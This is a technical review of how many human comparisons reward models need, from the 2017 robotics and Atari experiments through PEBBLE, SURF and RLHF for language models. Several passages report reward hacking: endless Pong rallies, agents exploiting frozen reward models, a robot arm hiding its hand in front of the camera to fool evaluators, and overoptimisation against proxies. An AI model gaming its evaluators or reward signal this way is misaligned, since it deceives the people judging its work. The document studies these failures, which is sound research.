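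Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole on a cart. With 700 labels, they could nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, although training was less stable. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, but in the worst case people had to give twice as many labels for the same result. An author supplied the labels for two of the tasks, including the one in which a robot called Cheetah has to run.

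On the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues asked the contractors to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and this apparently helped it learn. The task's own reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

A less expected result was that 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than the true reward from which the program had derived them. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. One of the NeurIPS reviewers was not convinced, because the labels contain less information than the true reward. A less informative reward can still be easier to learn from, as in the obstacle task of Finn and colleagues. The comparison was not quite even,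 though, and in the conference version Christiano and colleagues added that changes in reward scale, or in a setting that encourages the policy to explore, might also explain the difference.

The seven Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games their labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40 per cent fewer. The gap could be due to human error, disagreements between contractors, or the contractors' uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of training.

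With synthetic labels, the results varied by game:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning.
- In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, the policy eventually performed near that level but learned more slowly.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, it improved substantially but never caught up. It scored about 20 points in *Breakout*, or 50 with enough labels.

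Human labels produced one clear failure and one clear success. The failure was in *Qbert*, where the player hops around a pyramid to recolour its blocks. The policy never learned to complete the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of this game might be confusing and hard to judge. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also counted *Breakout* among the games where the system failed altogether.

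The success was *Enduro*, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that starts by acting at random seldom overtakes anyone, so ordinary reinforcement learning has few rewards to learn from. Synthetic labels didn't help much either. But the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, and the policy trained on their labels did better than the baseline algorithm with the true reward. It did about as well as DQN, an older algorithm, so the human labels made up for a weakness specific to the baseline.

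The *Enduro* result also supports another NeurIPS reviewer's suspicion that people judge something closer to value (which counts likely later rewards) than to immediate reward. A person who sees a car closing in on another can anticipate that it will soon overtake, while the program that supplies synthetic labels counts only the points scored in the clip.

### How reliable the learning curves are

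The results with human labels come from one training run per task, while Christiano and colleagues averaged the other results over five runs for the robots and three for the Atari games. Small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels may therefore be due to chance. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and progress was irregular.

The variation between runs can be large. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a programmer's side project to rebuild the system, which took about eight months and $850 of computing. One group of settings seemed to work on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but when the programmer ran it three more times, it succeeded only once. The code and settings were the programmer's own, so this result does not estimate how often the original system would fail,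 but it does show that one successful run is weak evidence that the settings work.

The programmer also found that training could fail even when the reward model predicted the labels well. An early version failed for a couple of months because of an error in how the code scaled the rewards and the screen images. OpenAI released an open-source version of the system in *Gathering human feedback*, including a reward model for use with any agent and a web application for collecting the comparisons.

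### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method is most useful where no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues trained three behaviours of this kind, using the same settings as before but supplying the labels themselves. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, and Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. With about 1,300 comparisons, a policy for *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars for much of an episode instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

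These behaviours had no true reward to be measured against, so the evidence consists of videos. The videos show that the robot performed the backflip, but not how many labels somebody unfamiliar with the system would have needed.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares learning from human feedback with programming the reward by hand. OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for it, about twice as long as judging the comparisons took. The function multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on the robot's height and several other quantities. The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but the result was much less elegant than the one trained on comparisons.

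### How much of the behaviour people watched

The published figures for the amount of human feedback differ by a factor of ten. In the abstract of the conference paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with the environment. The figure is about 0.1 per cent in the slightly different abstract in NeurIPS's online record and in DeepMind's announcement. The lower figure would match Christiano and colleagues' claim, in the paper's discussion, to have reduced the interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

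The experimental details support the higher figure. Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps. Even if no clips overlapped, the share of the steps they saw was

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0055$$

or 0.55 per cent. This is a reduction by a factor of about 180, closer to two orders of magnitude than three.

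The new behaviours needed more human feedback in proportion to the agent's experience. According to OpenAI, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Its 900 comparisons, each of two 1.5-second clips, contain 45 minutes of video, or 1.1 per cent of that time. The policy that kept level with other cars in *Enduro* trained for four million frames. People watched about 1.6 per cent of them if each frame corresponds to one step, and a larger share if the game produced several frames per step.

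The reduction is much larger when counted in labels instead of watched steps. In the Atari runs, people made about one comparison for every 9,000 steps, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward at each step. But a comparison takes longer than judging one step, so this ratio exaggerates the reduction in human time. The difference is clearest in hours, since 50 million steps at 15 steps per second amount to more than 900 hours of play, and the labelling took roughly five hours.

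### The cost of a label

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, the price of renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day. Five thousand labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the labels would save only $18 of the roughly $61 total.

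Leike and colleagues were less satisfied, writing in DeepMind's announcement that the number of comparisons, from several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. The disagreement depends largely on how long a comparison takes. The $36 estimate assumes a few seconds. If each comparison took three hours, like the detailed office inspection in *Concrete Problems*, 5,500 comparisons would take 16,500 hours and cost about $120,000 even at the minimum wage. The 2017 experiments reduced the number of judgements on tasks where each judgement was already quick.

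The estimate also covers only one successful run, leaving out any failed attempts and the time researchers spent designing the tasks and writing instructions. This extra work would matter less if a developer could reuse the reward model to train other policies, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones contributed to the results. They used synthetic labels throughout, 700 for the robotics tasks and about 5,500 for the Atari games.

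Choosing comparisons by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks the system did better when it chose pairs at random. Wilson and colleagues had found active selection substantially more efficient than random selection on four benchmark problems, but their method used a much simpler reward model and a more principled estimate of how informative each answer would be. The 2017 result cannot be due to people finding the selected clips hard to judge, because a program supplied all the answers. One possible explanation is that three models trained on largely the same labels share many mistakes, and disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all three make.

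Clip length made a large difference. The robots' reward models performed much worse when they learned from comparisons of single frames, and would have needed many more comparisons to match the original results. A longer clip conveys more information than a shorter one, but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge each clip. With very short clips, people spend most of their time understanding the situation, so shortening the clip further saves little time. With longer clips, the time grows in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one or two seconds long.

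"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested comparisons against scores, using each clip's true total reward as its score. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that exact totals are hard to predict. In the Atari games, the system avoided this difficulty by reducing each reward more or less to its sign, and neither type of label was consistently better. The paper's main reason for using comparisons was that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, which this experiment did not test.

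The most serious failure occurred when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In *Pong*, a two-player game like table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

In *Pong*, for example, a player earns 1 point for getting the ball past the opponent and loses 1 for missing it. An untrained policy misses constantly and hardly ever scores, so the early clips probably contain many misses and few winning shots. Suppose the reward model learns that a miss is worth −1 and everything else about 0. An endless rally then earns 0, the highest total available, while a policy that takes risks to win points will sometimes miss and earn less. Leike and colleagues gave a related explanation, that the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations it has no feedback on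 and may overestimate them.

The endless rallies are reward hacking, although every label was correct. The roughly 5,000 labels covered the policy's early behaviour but not the behaviour that training later produced. If people keep comparing clips throughout training, they will eventually see the rallies and can prefer clips in which the policy wins a point. This is a practical reason to train the reward model alongside the policy, as Christiano had proposed in his earlier essays. Doing so requires a person to be available for the whole run, even if the total labelling time is short.

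### Whether the reward model can train another policy

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The policy's good behaviour does not answer this, because the policy and the reward model are trained together. The reward model may be accurate only for situations that this policy encountered during training.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model and a policy together on synthetic comparisons, following the 2017 method closely. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model has captured the task, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

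In the Cheetah task, a new policy trained on the reward model often did much worse than the original policy. McKinney and colleagues varied how much practice the original policy received, from one million to eight million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original policy improved, but the new policies got worse. They trained the system ten times with each amount of practice and then trained five new policies on each reward model, so the trend does not depend on one or two lucky runs.

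McKinney and colleagues hypothesised that the labels explain this. When the original policy had more practice, it soon became good at running, so most of the clips showed it running well and gave the reward model little information about how a beginner should improve. A new policy begins by moving at random, which is where the reward model would be least reliable. They did not see the same effect of practice in their smallest environments.

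One of those environments had two rooms with a doorway between them, and the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had few labels from there and sometimes mistakenly gave parts of it a very high reward. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because averaging their rewards lowered the mistakenly high ones. The ensemble barely changed the original policy's performance, so a developer who looked only at that policy would have missed the benefit.

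The tasks were simple and the labels synthetic, so the results may not carry over to larger systems. The results still affect how to measure label efficiency, meaning how good a policy becomes for a given number of labels or hours of human time. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward model cannot train a new policy is better described as a way to learn a policy. In that case, 700 comparisons produce one policy, and a developer who wants to train a different network on the same task may have to collect more.

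### Tasks that people could judge

The 2017 experiments addressed the expense of human judgement with a method that learned well from a small number of comparisons. The judges could usually tell within a few seconds which clip was better. This was because a robot that falls over looks worse than one that runs, and somebody who has never done a backflip can still recognise one. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the system's performance was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

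OpenAI also described a case in which human evaluators misjudged a robot's behavior. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More labels would have reinforced this trick, because the evaluators preferred the clips in which it worked. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

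## How many labels reward models have needed since 2018

The 2017 system took about 700 comparisons to train a simulated robot and 5,500 to train a policy for an Atari game. For robots, later methods reduced this to a few hundred, and in one case to 50. Language models, which became the main use of reward models, took tens of thousands. Most of the published savings come from experiments in which a program or another model replaces the human judge. Researchers can repeat these experiments many times, but it is unclear how much of the saving would remain with human judges.

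### Demonstrations as a second source of information

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started from two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that starts out acting randomly gives the judge little worth comparing. Each choice between two clips also conveys at most one bit of information, so a person making 750 choices an hour conveys only a few hundred bits. A person conveys far more by playing the game for the agent to watch.

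Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then improved by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of labelling, and they also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. Most runs used synthetic labels based on the game score.

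Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but the benefit varied by game. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, the agent made no progress without demonstrations, however many comparisons it had. In *Qbert*, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without them. In *Enduro*, demonstrations made the agent worse, because the expert averaged only 641 while an agent trained on comparisons alone reached 1,600.

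The recordings also supplied labels without further human labelling. The system paired clips of the agent's early behaviour with clips of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. The first 500 comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this produced another 1,000 labels. They helped in the three games that were hardest to explore and hurt in *Breakout*, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

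Comparisons made it hard to convey how much better one clip was than another. A judge who compares a clip worth 10 points with a better one gives the same label whether the better clip is worth 11 points or 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if it also sees pairs that link the values in between. This was one reason the agent never learned to surface in *Seaquest*, a submarine game in which bringing divers up is worth much more than shooting an enemy.

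### When the labelling stops

In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly. The models matched the true score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that the model gave at slightly the wrong moment.

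Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Labelling throughout training prevented it, as it had prevented the endless *Pong* rallies in 2017. It also makes the total number of labels hard to predict from the task alone, because some labels are needed to correct errors in the reward model that the policy exploits.

### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

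Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used their PEBBLE algorithm to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900.

The first is to make the opening questions more informative. Before anybody gives a label, the robot practises for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

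Here $s_t$ is the current situation, a list of numbers such as joint angles, and $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th most similar situation in the robot's memory. The reward is high when even similar situations in memory differ greatly from the current one. By the time a person sees the first clips, the robot has moved in many different ways, so the clips differ enough for the person to choose between them.

The second is to reuse old experience. The 2017 system learned only from recent behaviour, because rewards from an earlier version of the reward model would be out of date. PEBBLE stores all the robot's experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, so a new label can change what the robot learns from all its past experience. In tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved results greatly, and adding the initial practice improved them further.

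The two backflips are not a controlled comparison, because the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm had improved since 2017. The researchers themselves judged the new backflip, and the evidence is again a video. A fairer test used labels from a program, called a scripted judge. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent that saw the true reward at every step. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

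A standard hand-written reward gave its maximum score to a two-legged robot that walked using only one leg. Lee, Smith and Abbeel used only 200 human comparisons to correct this and train the robot to walk on both legs.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number further by adding labels that no person had given. The reward model predicts the judge's choice for unlabelled pairs of clips. If it gives one clip a probability above a threshold, 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task, the method uses that prediction as a training label. The method also cuts shorter pieces at random from labelled clips, on the assumption that the judge would still prefer the same one. A single human choice can then provide many slightly different training examples.

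After 400 comparisons, SURF did as well as an agent given the true reward in a task where a robot arm has to open a window. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 comparisons to do the same. SURF's advantage was greatest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. Again, the judge was a program that never made a mistake.

Labelling by prediction is a form of semi-supervised learning, which Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Ibarz and colleagues tried a different semi-supervised technique on Atari games, but it improved results little and made training less stable. The success of SURF suggests that those poor results were due to the choice of technique or task. But a predicted label cannot correct the reward model. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the wrong label goes into its training data. The confidence threshold limits these errors, and Park and colleagues got worse results when they lowered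 it to 0.95.

### Asking about groups of clips

Researchers can also save time by asking users to compare groups of behaviours. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) display all of a robot's recent behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches. The user selects two groups and decides which is closer to the desired behaviour. The system suggests groups to compare, but the user can choose others.

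In an evaluation with experts, this interface elicited 86.7 per cent more preferences than pairwise comparison. In a separate simulation on six robotics tasks, the final policies earned 69.34 per cent more reward. Because these figures come from separate evaluations, they do not show that the experts' extra preferences caused an improvement of that size.

Labels are also harder to count when people compare groups of behaviours. CLRVis, an earlier groupwise system, turned a comparison between groups of $m$ and $n$ behaviours into $m \times n$ pairwise labels. A single decision to prefer a group of four to a group of five would then produce 20 labels. If the preferred group contains one bad clip, five of those labels may be wrong. Kompatscher and colleagues build their training data differently, but a group decision still gives less information than judging each pair separately would.

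### Judges who make mistakes

PEBBLE and SURF owe their benchmark results to a judge who is always right. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested PEBBLE and the 2017 method with simulated judges who behave more like people. One kind chooses between clips $\sigma^i$ and $\sigma^j$ of $H$ steps with the probability

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^j_t\right)}$$

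where $r^i_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$. The number $\beta$ sets how consistent the judge is. At zero the judge chooses at random, and as it grows the judge always picks the better clip. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 makes the judge short-sighted. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 25 steps, the first step counts only 8 per cent as much as the last. Other simulated judges give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, declare a tie when two clips are about equally good, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything worthwhile.

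Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than forced choices. But both methods often did poorly when the judge could give wrong answers, either by flipping 10 per cent of its answers or by choosing inconsistently ($\beta = 1$). Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the model on softened answers such as 0.95 instead of 1, did not solve the problem.

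An error rate of 10 per cent is realistic, since Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. These errors made little difference in most Atari games but significantly hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The study used thousands of labels per game, however, and a method that relies on 50 or 100 has fewer correct labels to outweigh each wrong one. Later methods designed specifically for noisy preferences include *RIME* (2024), which uses scripted judges of the same kind.

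### Tens of thousands of comparisons for language

Language model developers apply the same method to written answers instead of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI published three early applications. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue a text in a given style and to summarise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions.

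| Work | Task | Comparisons collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continue a text with positive sentiment or physical description | About 5,000 per style | For sentiment, people preferred the results to those of a model trained on an automatic sentiment score |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarise news articles and Reddit posts | About 60,000 per dataset | The models mostly copied sentences from the text |
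| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarise Reddit posts | About 65,000 | The summaries were significantly better than the human-written references |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Follow instructions of many kinds | Rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts | People preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion |

The units differ from row to row. In 2019, labellers picked the best of four texts, which takes longer than choosing between two but gives more information. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the InstructGPT data contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs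 from each prompt together instead.

A reward model needs fewer labels for a backflip than for a language model, mainly because a backflip is a single behaviour. Every clip shows the same robot in the same place, so what the reward model learns from one comparison applies to nearly all the others. Language model users ask for poems, summaries and code. A reward model learns little about which of two programs is better from a comparison between two poems, so the labels have to cover a much wider range of tasks.

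Disagreement between labellers adds to the number, though probably less. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If each labeller errs independently, that rate of agreement means that each is right about 84 per cent of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. A choice that is right with probability $p$ carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

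bits of information. This is 0.37 bits at 84 per cent accuracy and 0.71 at 95 per cent, which is about the accuracy of the more careful Atari contractors. On these assumptions, noise would roughly double the number of labels. It cannot account for an increase from 900 to 60,000.

Reward models would need far more labels without pretraining. A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text before anyone collects a comparison. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the preference data at tens of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), compared with trillions for pretraining. The reward model usually starts from a pretrained network too, so it can already represent whether a text is cheerful or whether a sentence follows from the last one. It only has to learn from the labels which of these properties people want. In the Atari experiments, by contrast,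 the reward model had to use the same few thousand labels to learn both how to interpret the screen and how to predict what people preferred.

Pretraining also explains why 5,000 comparisons were enough for a change of style. The pretrained model could already write cheerfully, and training made it do so more often. Pretraining also helps the model apply what it learns to new material. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models on Reddit posts, but the models summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news.

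The two summarisation projects collected almost the same number of comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues got much better results. Their larger models account for some of the difference. They also worked more closely with their labellers, because labellers in the earlier project had not always judged what the researchers meant by quality. Ziegler and colleagues had suspected that their copying models exploited labellers' simple rules of thumb.

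### How far a developer can optimise a reward model

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model so hard that the score keeps rising while true quality falls, as happened with the Atari agents trained on frozen reward models. Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder form in language models. The further they let a policy move from the original model, the higher its reward and the less natural its writing. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model.

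In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a policy's outputs rises and then falls as the policy is optimised against a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human labels, as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold score.

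They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The gain in gold score then followed one of two formulas. The first is for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning:

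$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains at first and $\beta$ how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. For best-of-$n$ selection, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ with a gain of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the gain is back to zero, although the proxy's own score is still rising. If a better proxy halves $\beta$, the peak moves to $d = 4$, with a gain of 2. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so it moves out even faster as $\beta$ falls.

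More labels improved the proxies in this way only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and policies trained on them gained little. Beyond that minimum, gold scores rose higher and declined less as labels were added, and larger proxies generally benefited faster. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula relating the size of the proxy to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but none for the number of labels.

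The gold model was a trained network, so the curves show how a small reward model departs from a larger one. If the gold model had learned a mistake from its human labellers, a policy that exploited the mistake would have counted as an improvement. The formulas may still describe the general shape of overoptimisation, but a developer cannot use them to tell when people would start to dislike the results.

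### Choosing comparisons while the model learns

In the simplest form of RLHF, the developer collects all the labels on answers from the original model before training. In an online method, the developer collects labels on the current policy's answers throughout training, as in the 2017 system. An active method also involves selecting which answers to label.

Active selection had mixed results in games and robotics. In 2017, choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed did not reliably help. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this method because it was no better than random selection and slowed training. In PEBBLE and B-Pref, choosing uncertain comparisons helped on tasks with a four-legged robot, but Lee, Smith and Abbeel found no extra gain on simpler tasks.

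Theory gives some reasons to expect more from preference-based exploration in language models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two answers differ in reward by 10, the worse one wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so estimating the gap from that pair would take very many labels. For some earlier online methods, the number of labels needed to guarantee a good result grows exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents a method for which that number grows only polynomially. In experiments, the method matched existing ones and sometimes outperformed them, a smaller advantage than the theory might suggest.

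Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus questions on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified slot-machine version of the problem, they prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ sets the balance between higher reward and staying close to the original model. At $\beta = 1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the problem Krueger and colleagues studied, where the agent gives up some reward each time it observes its reward.

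The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a group that includes Benjamin Van Roy, trained a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, one comparison per prompt. Their method works in batches of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
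2. One hundred small networks, which share the main body of the reward model, each predict which answer in a pair the judge would prefer.
3. The system asks the judge about the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. It updates the reward model, then the policy, and goes on to the next batch.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so the judge's choice shows which answer the judge prefers.

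Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to favour an answer $Y$ over an alternative $Y'$:

$$p(Y \succeq Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the judge prefers $Y$. If $p$ is 0.7, the signals for the two answers would normally be +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative value of $\epsilon = 0.05$, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy raises the probability of the better answer a little more than it lowers that of the worse one. Lowering the learning rate could also delay the collapse, but it gave worse results.

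With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. This tenfold saving is a measurement. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would achieve what offline training needs a billion for, a saving of a thousandfold. For this they fitted each method's win rate against the original model to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and extended both curves. One million labels is five times the number of prompts in the experiment, and one billion is 5,000 times that number.

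Small errors in the fitted exponents would greatly change the projected saving at that distance. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected saving would be about 230-fold. The projection also assumes that offline training keeps improving along the same curve, but Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, in which much more preference data brought only insignificant gains with existing methods.

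All 200,000 labels came from a reward model rather than from people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model supplied the win rates. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the choices of such a large model are complex enough, but they did not test this. The method also uses more computation to save labels, as the policy generates about 32 answers for every comparison. This is worthwhile if human time is the main expense.

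Even the measured saving is larger than the two- to fivefold gains that Asghari and colleagues attribute to earlier work on active selection. Much of that saving may come from online learning alone, which they also credit with an enormous gain.

### Labels from models and from web text

Developers can use a model to produce labels for real products as well as for experiments. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model use a list of principles written by people to decide which of two answers was less harmful. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by researchers at Google, compared human and model labels on summarisation and dialogue and found that people rated the resulting models about equally.

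Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without a judge of any kind in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages into short passages and split each passage into a beginning and a continuation. The reward model learned to score each beginning's real continuation higher than the continuations of the other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages produces $32 \times 31 = 992$ comparisons.

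Training on 11 million tokens of this text raised a three-billion-parameter model's average score by up to 7.7 percentage points on RewardBench v2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The model gained up to 16.1 points on mathematics questions and also improved on safety questions. The average gain fell to only 0.8 points when Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences. They think this made the wrong continuations too easy to spot, because more of them came from unrelated pages.

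These gains started from a low base. Models with three billion and seven billion parameters reached average scores of 36.2 and 57.0 per cent, respectively. Still, when Fan and colleagues used their reward models to choose among answers to mathematics problems or to train a policy, the models matched or outperformed strong reward models of similar size trained on curated preferences.

The method probably works well for mathematics because the real continuation of a calculation usually follows from its beginning, so a reward model that recognises it has learned something about correct reasoning. The model is less likely to learn whether a user wants a short answer, or whether a fluent passage is false, since false web pages continue fluently too. It can also be overoptimised. Without a term that kept its scores close to zero, one reward model did better than random choice when picking from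 small sets of answers but worse when picking from larger sets, of up to 32 answers.

An AI labeller reduces the cost of a label to almost nothing, so people's limited time goes into checking the labeller. Suppose a model provides 200,000 labels that would each have taken a person one minute, or about 3,300 hours in total. People can check a random 400 of them in less than seven hours. If they disagree with 40, the rate of disagreement across all the labels is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. As in the cleaning robot example, a few judgements that take more effort are used to calibrate many that take less.

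Like the robot's inspections, the checks have to continue throughout training, because the error rate may average 10 per cent on early answers but be much higher on the answers the policy learns to produce. The checkers must also be able to tell which answer is better.

### Learning the wrong preference efficiently

Experiments on label efficiency measure how quickly a policy learns to match the preferences of the judge that provides the labels. A scripted judge is correct by definition. With a simulated judge, such as the Gemini-based one, a policy counts as improved if its outputs better match the simulator's preferences, so neither kind of experiment can show that the labels were worth learning from.

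Sincere labels can mislead. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues paid more attention to whether the player hit the ball than to whether it scored. The agent learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked down clips in which the player died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. These were reasonable judgements of short clips, and a more efficient method would have learned the same behaviour from fewer of them.

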